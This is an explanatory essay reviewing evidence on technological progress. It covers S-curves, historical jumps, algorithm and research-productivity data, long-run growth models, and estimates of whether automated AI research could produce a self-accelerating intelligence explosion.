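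A series of S-curves can add up to steady exponential growth. In the invented example below, each new approach has a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one's and reaches half its ceiling ten years after the previous one did.

| Year | First approach | Second approach | Third approach | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
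| 10 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 10 | 92 | 92 |

The best available level rises tenfold every decade, although each approach eventually reaches a ceiling. In year 10 the third approach is still much worse than the second, so a firm that judged it by its current performance would drop it. If nobody developed it, the best level would stop rising at 10. The steady trend depends on successors arriving at regular intervals, each with a ceiling higher by the same multiple. If the intervals shortened, growth would be super-exponential.

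Computing hardware is the usual real example. Putting relays, vacuum tubes and chips on one chart requires a measure that applies to all of them, such as calculations per dollar rather than transistors per chip. Farmer and Lafond cite two long-run studies of computers that indicate super-exponential improvement, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less. But Kurzweil's five approaches to computing provide only four transitions, too few to show that a sixth approach will arrive on time. An accelerating record doesn't prove feedback either, since his own equations produced acceleration only when outside spending grew.

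### A search for sudden jumps

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas, including ships, bridges, explosives and chess programs. The researchers measured a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than 10 years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out an ordinary continuation.

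They found 88 jumps of more than 10 years, of which 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
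- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- YBa2Cu3O7, a material that superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) at unusually high temperatures

At least one large, robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

These percentages are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for jumps. In its notes on method, AI Impacts (2019) describes the sample as probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate review of 50 technologies, which found big jumps in 12. Its author supposes that a third of those would count as large and robust after a more thorough check, which would make the share 8%.

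Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger when the earlier trend was slow. If a technology suddenly doubles in performance, it jumps 14 years ahead of a trend that grows by 5% a year, but 139 years ahead of one that grows by 0.5%. Only the second jump is large in AI Impacts' sense, although both technologies improved by the same factor.

### A higher level or a faster rate

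A breakthrough may raise a technology's performance once or make it grow faster from then on. Suppose performance grows by 5% a year. A one-time doubling puts it permanently 14 years ahead of the old trend. If the growth rate instead rises to 10%, performance doesn't jump, but it reaches double the old trend after 15 years and ten times after 50.

The pyramids raised the record height for a structure. Djoser's stood 62.5 metres tall, when the previous record was about 13 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years after that. With superconductors, the rate of progress rose as well as the level. The highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of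 European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She infers that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may come from the method, because if growth speeds up and the next measurement is some years later, that measurement will lie far above the old trend and count as a jump, even if the technology made no sudden leap. A faster rate also doesn't establish feedback, since a new class of materials may offer more easy improvements than the old one.

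The size of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships came close to singular growth. It rose roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that heads to infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. Two measures of size contain 17 jumps of more than 10 years' progress if researchers assume linear or exponential growth, but none if they assume the hyperbola. The hyperbola did not predict the limit that shipbuilders were about to meet. The *Great Eastern*, launched shortly before the asymptote, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for 40 years.

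### What the choice of metric can create or hide

Some jumps in a record occur because a technology has to pass a threshold before it can compete for the record. The first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. Planes kept getting faster, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once.

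The first transatlantic telegraph cable greatly sped up communication only for short messages. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per unit of weight equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective, though much less pleasant, treatment.

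Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for all other measures. A builder can usually push one feature far ahead by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs never jumped by more than 10 years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

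Collections of long cost records probably also contain too many successes, because a technology that stops improving early seldom stays on the market long enough to leave decades of prices. Famous technologies are an even worse sample, since many became famous because they kept improving. Coal is an exception, as people kept buying it for 150 years although its price had no downward trend.

### Algorithms improve very unevenly

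A sample drawn from textbooks is less biased toward successes, because textbooks cover important problems whether or not anyone has found better ways to solve them. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traced 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family consists of all the exact methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. A new method counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

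Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, far faster than computer chips. The typical family had only one or two improvements after its first algorithm, so these averages hide long plateaus, whereas chip performance improved much more smoothly. For example, the original method for building the best possible search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, took exponentially more steps as the number of items grew. Two discoveries in 1971 made the problem manageable, and by 2021 no exact method had done better.

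Progress also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, but the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may have run out, or that researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Some families had also reached a proven limit, which few other technologies have. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and the best known methods already achieve this.

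The size of an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Replacing a method that needs n² steps with one that needs n log n makes the work about 100 times as fast for 1,000 items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. The share of the algorithm families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems with 1,000 items and 43% for problems with a billion.

### Where progress in AI algorithms came from

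Scale matters in a similar way for language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain a published estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of training these models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They reversed improvements in a small modern network one at a time and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so together they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

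Gundlach and colleagues then compared networks of different sizes. Before 2017 the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The transformer, which processes many words at once, replaced it. To reach an easy loss target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, and to reach a harder target it needed 29 times less, so its advantage grew with scale. The other change whose value depended on scale was the Chinchilla rule, a better way of dividing computation between a larger network and more text. The table gives their estimates for the computing budgets of 2023.

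| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

If this is right, one design change produced most of the progress, and the many smaller refinements contributed little. But the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million adjustable values, far smaller than the leading models of that year. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the progress if the measured difference in scaling were 25% larger or smaller. Better settings for the LSTM could still narrow the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale it. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the published estimate. Better training data might explain some of the difference,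 but Gundlach and colleagues did not test its effect. They cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. If developers kept training the same kind of transformer on these growing budgets and discovered nothing new, their efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Using the first figure to estimate the returns to research would therefore credit researchers with gains that came from larger computing budgets.

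Computers may also help researchers find new algorithms. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of good ideas that take too much computation to explore until hardware improves. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would eventually run short of ideas they could test. They might also overlook the best ones, because some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small trials but better at full scale, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues' results leave open.

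## Economy-wide data on research productivity and long-run growth

A price record shows how fast a technology improved but not how much research the improvement took. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures both, for several industries and for the American economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced that growth. If 1,000 researchers once raised chip density by 35% a year and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

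Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of graduates. Adjusting spending only for price inflation would be misleading, because wages rise as technology improves. A team of constant size would then appear to cost more every year, and its steady results would look like a decline in productivity. The figures in the table come from their 2017 working paper of the same title.

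| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

For heart disease, research effort is measured by the number of published clinical trials and its result by years of life saved. In cancer research, each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms in a separate sample. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) summarized the finding as a need to double research effort every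 13 years just to keep growth constant.

### The same decline with very different returns

These figures measure how hard it is to achieve percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. If we instead count the transistors added to a chip each year, a researcher in 2014 achieved about 160,000 times as much as one in 1971.

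The essay *Draft for comment* argues that readers outside academic economics have misunderstood the result, which does not by itself imply stagnation. For example, chip density doubled about 21 times while the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. Density grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, which puts the returns to research (r) at about 5. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β, the parameter in Jones's equation that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3.1. If no research effort is duplicated, r is then about 0.3.

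Research productivity fell at roughly similar rates in the two cases, by 6.8% and 5.1% a year, but the cases are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. If the researchers had been programs whose number grew in proportion to chip density, chip-making would have had runaway growth. The figure of 5 for chip research may be too high, though, because some of the ideas probably came from other fields, such as materials science.

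### Objections to the measure

The measured fall in research productivity depends heavily on whose research is counted. For chips, the fall is 8-fold if each firm's research budget is counted in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and 26-fold on a broad count. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, because Intel was tiny in 1971. Adding research on crop protection cuts the fall for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and turns a fall into a rise for cotton. The figure for research effort across the whole economy includes spending on films, music and books. Duplicated work also matters. If λ, the exponent for duplication in Jones's equation, is 0.75, an 18-fold rise in chip research has the effect of a 9-fold rise. These choices greatly change the size of the decline, but they eliminate it only for cotton.

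The measures of output also leave out improvements in quality. Transistor counts don't reflect power use, drug counts give a minor remedy the same weight as a cure, and national statistics omit much of the improvement in goods. The economist Brad De Long allowed for this by multiplying the growth of world output between 1800 and 2000 by a further factor of four, which adds about 0.7% a year. A correction of that size is too small to account for the measured fall in American research productivity. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so for research productivity to have stayed constant, true productivity growth would have to be 23 times as fast as it was then.

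Research productivity has fallen for the economy as a whole, a figure that includes new fields. This counts against the possibility, suggested by Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, that productivity could fall in every established field but hold steady overall as researchers move to fresh ones. Productivity has also fallen within single fields, which is evidence against other economists' argument that the overall figure falls only because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. A mixture of the two effects is harder to exclude, and the single fields may not be typical, because Bloom and colleagues chose them partly for the quality of the records.

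### When more output meant more people

There are no data on research spending in ancient times, but historians have estimated population sizes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used such estimates to look for feedback between population and technology over a million years. In his model, land is limited, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Everyone also has the same chance of inventing something that others can copy, so technology grows faster when there are more people. In the simplest version, the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, which means a growth exponent of 2.

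Ashraf and Galor (2011) support the first part. They found that before 1500, better technology had no significant effect on income per person.

Kremer's basic regression gives 0.52 percentage points of annual growth for every billion people, with an intercept close to zero. The table compares the regression line with his data.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
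|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 BC | 3.3 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 the Old World, the largest region, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer's model predicts this order, but there are only five regions, and the larger ones also had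 more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

This history is the main case of feedback outweighing diminishing returns, because growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose land accounts for a tenth of production. Doubling the people and tools on the same land cuts output per person by 7%, so technology has to be about 7% better to support them. If β is 3.1, as in the modern economy, that improvement makes ideas harder to find, and each person adds 19% less to the growth rate. But with twice as many people, technology grows 61% faster than before. The feedback was strong because a small improvement in technology could support many more potential inventors.

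The result is sensitive to land's share of production. If that share is a third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, technology has to improve by 26% before population can double. With the same β, each person's contribution then falls by half, which cancels the gain from having twice as many people.

### The break in the twentieth century

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But world population growth peaked within a decade or so. Women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. Kremer's statistical tests give only weak evidence of a break around 1970, but he still thought this slowdown differed from earlier ones because rising income caused it, not war or plague.

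Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in birth rates can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. The feedback between output and population ended when extra output no longer led to extra people. In Jones's model, steady growth then depends on a steadily growing research workforce.

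This explanation does not fully account for why American income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Income may have kept growing partly because the country put a growing share of its resources into research. Research effort rose by 4.3% a year after the 1930s, far faster than population, but the share of resources spent on research cannot rise forever.

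Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output, which keeps rising when people get richer instead of more numerous. He also added random shocks, each of which alters all later growth. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Leaving the shocks aside, his equation is

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

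where Y is world output, s sets the pace, δ allows for depreciation and B is the strength of the feedback. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he put B at 0.55. This is a growth exponent of about 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by roughly 46%.

In Roodman's preferred estimate, the chance that random shocks keep output from ever reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it is 2047. He regards the infinity as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. In one simulation in which production used up natural resources, output headed for an explosion and then collapsed to zero.

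The model fits recent history badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was high in the range the model predicted from the previous observation, but since 1960 each observation has been lower in its range than the one before. A date of 2047 therefore depends on the old relationship still holding, even though growth has fallen increasingly short of it for 60 years.

### How much the ancient data can bear

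The estimates behind these models are very rough. One database that Roodman used gives the uncertainty in world population as plus or minus 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. For 300,000 BC, the usual figure of one million people comes from multiplying an assumed inhabited area by an assumed density. This method shows growth whenever people settle new land, even if their technology stays the same. Most lists also include figures copied from earlier ones, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

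Estimates of world output are even less certain. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for everyone in 10,000 BC, then filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. His series therefore shows income falling after the Black Death, when historians think it rose in Europe. Raising or lowering the ancient figures in line with their uncertainty kept his median date between 2043 and 2050. This shows that the forecast depends little on the exact ancient levels, but it is a weaker test of whether growth followed the proposed curve, because it shifts all the old figures in the same direction.

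Kremer points out that random errors in the population estimates would bias the data against his result. If an estimate is too low, growth to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. His result also holds if he drops the data from before 200 BC.

Averages over long periods fit strict proportionality less well. Population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Interpolating from Kremer's data suggests that average population was about 13 times as high in the second period, so growth should have been about 13 times as fast, but it only doubled. Growth clearly accelerated over human history, but the evidence for a precise law comes largely from the last few centuries, when many other things were also changing.

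### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Hanson (2000) models the same history as a sequence of separate growth modes, such as hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows exponentially at its own constant rate, and world output is their sum. The faster modes existed from the beginning but were at first too small to notice. The overall growth rate rises when a faster mode becomes large enough, then stays constant until the next one does. This requires no feedback from output to growth, so if Hanson is right, the long acceleration is much weaker evidence that feedback overcame diminishing returns.

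Hanson projected that the next growth mode might double output in a matter of days. Such figures come from extrapolating past speed-ups, as a rough calculation shows. By Kremer's estimates, population took at least 95,000 years to double before 10,000 BC and about 1,900 years between then and AD 1, and world output most recently doubled in 19 years. Doubling became about 50 times as fast, and then about 100 times as fast again. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between 70 and 140 days. But two speed-ups are hardly enough to establish a pattern, and the calculation doesn't include a cause for a third.

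The steady growth of recent decades and the run of high observations during the Industrial Revolution both fit separate growth modes better than a smooth curve. The data can't show whether farming brought a sudden jump or a slow acceleration, because Kremer's table has nothing between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC. Most of his early figures also come from a source that assumed population rises after a major invention and then levels off, which could have added false steps to the data. In his own tests, Kremer found a break around 1800 only when he left out the years after 1960.

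Hanson's series is not an independent check, because De Long constructed it largely from the population figures that Kremer used and estimated missing incomes from a relationship observed from about 1850 to 1950.

### Counting inventions and disruptive papers

The physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure innovation directly in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took important inventions and discoveries from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. This rate peaked in 1873 and then declined. But world population quadrupled between 1875 and 1990, so the rate could have fallen by three-quarters even if the number of innovations per year stayed constant. The decline also depends on how many recent advances the compilers of the list recognised as important.

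Citations can be used to measure innovation without relying on someone to compile a list of important advances. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) used them to score how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it without citing the works it built on, which suggests that it replaced them. It scores close to −1 if they usually cite both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant.

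Critics argue that much of the measured decline is an artifact of the citation records. Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 once anyone cites it, and that older papers are more likely to have such gaps. Other critics note that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a paper and something it built on. Park and colleagues maintain that a decline remains after they allow for missing references. Even if it does, a constant number of highly disruptive papers from a much larger body of research would suggest that research productivity is falling, as Bloom and colleagues found, not that breakthroughs are ending.

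### Modis's missing milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes a stronger claim, that change itself has peaked. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, distilled from 13 sources. Modis assumes that all of them are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time, so his curve depends only on the dates.

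Modis fitted an S-curve and an exponential curve. The S-curve puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, with longer and longer gaps after that. The exponential curve put five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. He observed none of the five and concludes that the S-curve is the better description.

Modis's failed forecast was more extreme than ordinary exponential growth. The gaps between milestones on his curve shrink exponentially with the number of the milestone, not with time, and each is a little less than half as long as the one before. Such gaps have a finite sum, so the curve implies infinitely many milestones before 2022. If each milestone stood for the same percentage improvement, ordinary exponential growth would produce milestones at regular intervals. The forecast's failure is therefore evidence against singular growth on this measure, but it is little evidence about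 ordinary exponential growth.

Even the failure depends on who picks the milestones, because most of Modis's combine several events. One covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, and another covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. Someone grouping events as freely could count smartphones, gene editing and neural networks as one or two milestones since 1995. Five would be harder to justify, but the choice between none and two is largely a matter of judgement.

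The earlier acceleration has the same weakness, because people remember more of the recent past and divide it more finely. The list treats the first two billion years of life on Earth as a single interval but includes three milestones from the twentieth century. Modis suggests that advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology and a human mission to Mars could qualify as a single milestone around 2033. A compiler who counted AI separately might date that milestone ten years earlier, and the earlier date would fit neither of Modis's curves.

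## Measurements of the feedback loop in AI development

A list of milestones is too coarse to show whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. The returns to software research, r, offer more direct evidence. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, growth would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

### Estimates of r for software

The simplest estimate of r, which gave about 5 for computer chips, divides the growth rate of the technology by that of research effort. This works only if both have grown at steady rates for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this ratio with statistical models that allow for random shocks. It measured research effort in chess by the number of tests that developers ran on Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and in the other fields by the number of people publishing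 papers.

| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | r from the simple ratio | r from the full model | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
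| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of limits. The ranges are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval.

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record. Each of the others combines a single average growth rate with starting assumptions so loose that r could have been anywhere from 0.03 to 37. One observation can narrow such a range but can't test the model behind it. The figure for SAT solvers is especially indirect, because Erdil and colleagues based it on the two-year doubling time of Moore's law and a published claim that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

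The chess estimate is based on 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, with a gain of about 99 Elo points counted as a doubling of efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. The full model gave 0.83, which is below the threshold of 1. Its estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β make the growth exponent 0.92. If Stockfish's gains in efficiency had been the only source of extra testing, progress would have slowed much as it does when p is 0.9. This result is uncertain because 0.83 is little more than one standard error below 1, and the data include a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

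In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought (2025) adjusted these estimates for modern AI. It reckoned that r might double because better tools and prompts add to the gains from better training, and might double again because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. Forethought then halved this to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress took place while computing power was growing. All these adjustments are judgements, and the last one moves much of the range below 1.

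An r below 1 would still allow rapid change at first. Suppose r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in about 300 days. With an r of 3, the same five doublings would take about 73 days.

### Counting research effort

As with computer chips, all these figures depend on what counts as research effort. For Stockfish, that could be the people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower count would probably grow faster and so give a lower r. Faster computers for experiments may also contribute, but neither count includes them.

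The same problem weakens the economy-wide evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues re-analysed Bloom and colleagues' American productivity data and found an r of about 0.25, close to the original figure. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. The tests could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research probably does raise productivity, but anyone estimating r from these data has to assume that it does.

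For language models, the growth in efficiency is as uncertain as the growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how much less computation developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. They also cite evidence that the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. The table shows the r that each combination of these growth rates implies.

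| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, leading models) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3 times (pretraining, an earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all methods, a later estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Staff numbers are also a poor measure of effort, since they usually include people who sell and run the products. They leave out the computing power a laboratory buys for experiments, which may have grown faster or slower than its staff.

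Even an accurate r for human researchers might not hold for AI researchers with fixed hardware, because larger computers may have kept making new improvements possible for the humans. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers designed algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of computers might look for different algorithms and find plenty.

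AI systems that do research may also differ from human researchers in quality. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of an AI system could all lack the same skill.

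### Does research run out of computing power?

A bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a tenth baker. If AI research is similar, adding many AI researchers would soon leave them waiting for computers to run their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

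In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so companies should have bought far more of it per employee if it is a good substitute for labor. From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee.

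They then changed the unit from raw computing power to experiments close to the scale of the leading models. If a company buys ten times as much computing power for research while its largest model becomes ten times as expensive to train, it can run only as many of these experiments as before. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

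With the estimated elasticity of 2.58, r above 1 is still the condition for runaway growth. With the other estimate, near zero, runaway growth occurs only if it would occur even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that each company used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results, especially the second, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in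 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

There are reasons to expect that research labor can partly substitute for computing power. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with spare time could also check experiments for errors before running them and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. But small experiments would be a poor guide to algorithms whose advantage, like the transformer's, grows with scale.

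Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in their 2025 article *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. Tadepalli reports their estimates of r as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Such figures show how quickly software improved while the numbers of researchers and computers were both growing, so on their own they cannot separate the two contributions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

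### Loops through software, chips and money

A shortage of computers matters less if AI can help produce them. Besides the software loop, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough judgements for each loop once AI has fully automated it, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

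| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy on Earth |

The slower loops, chip design and production, are more likely than software to accelerate. In chip design, each doubling of total past research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, similar to the r of about 5 in Bloom and colleagues' data. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the returns start at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises the returns further unless raw materials run short. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration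 at about 90% if all three loops run together. A burst of software progress could therefore end, and a slower acceleration through chips could follow years later.

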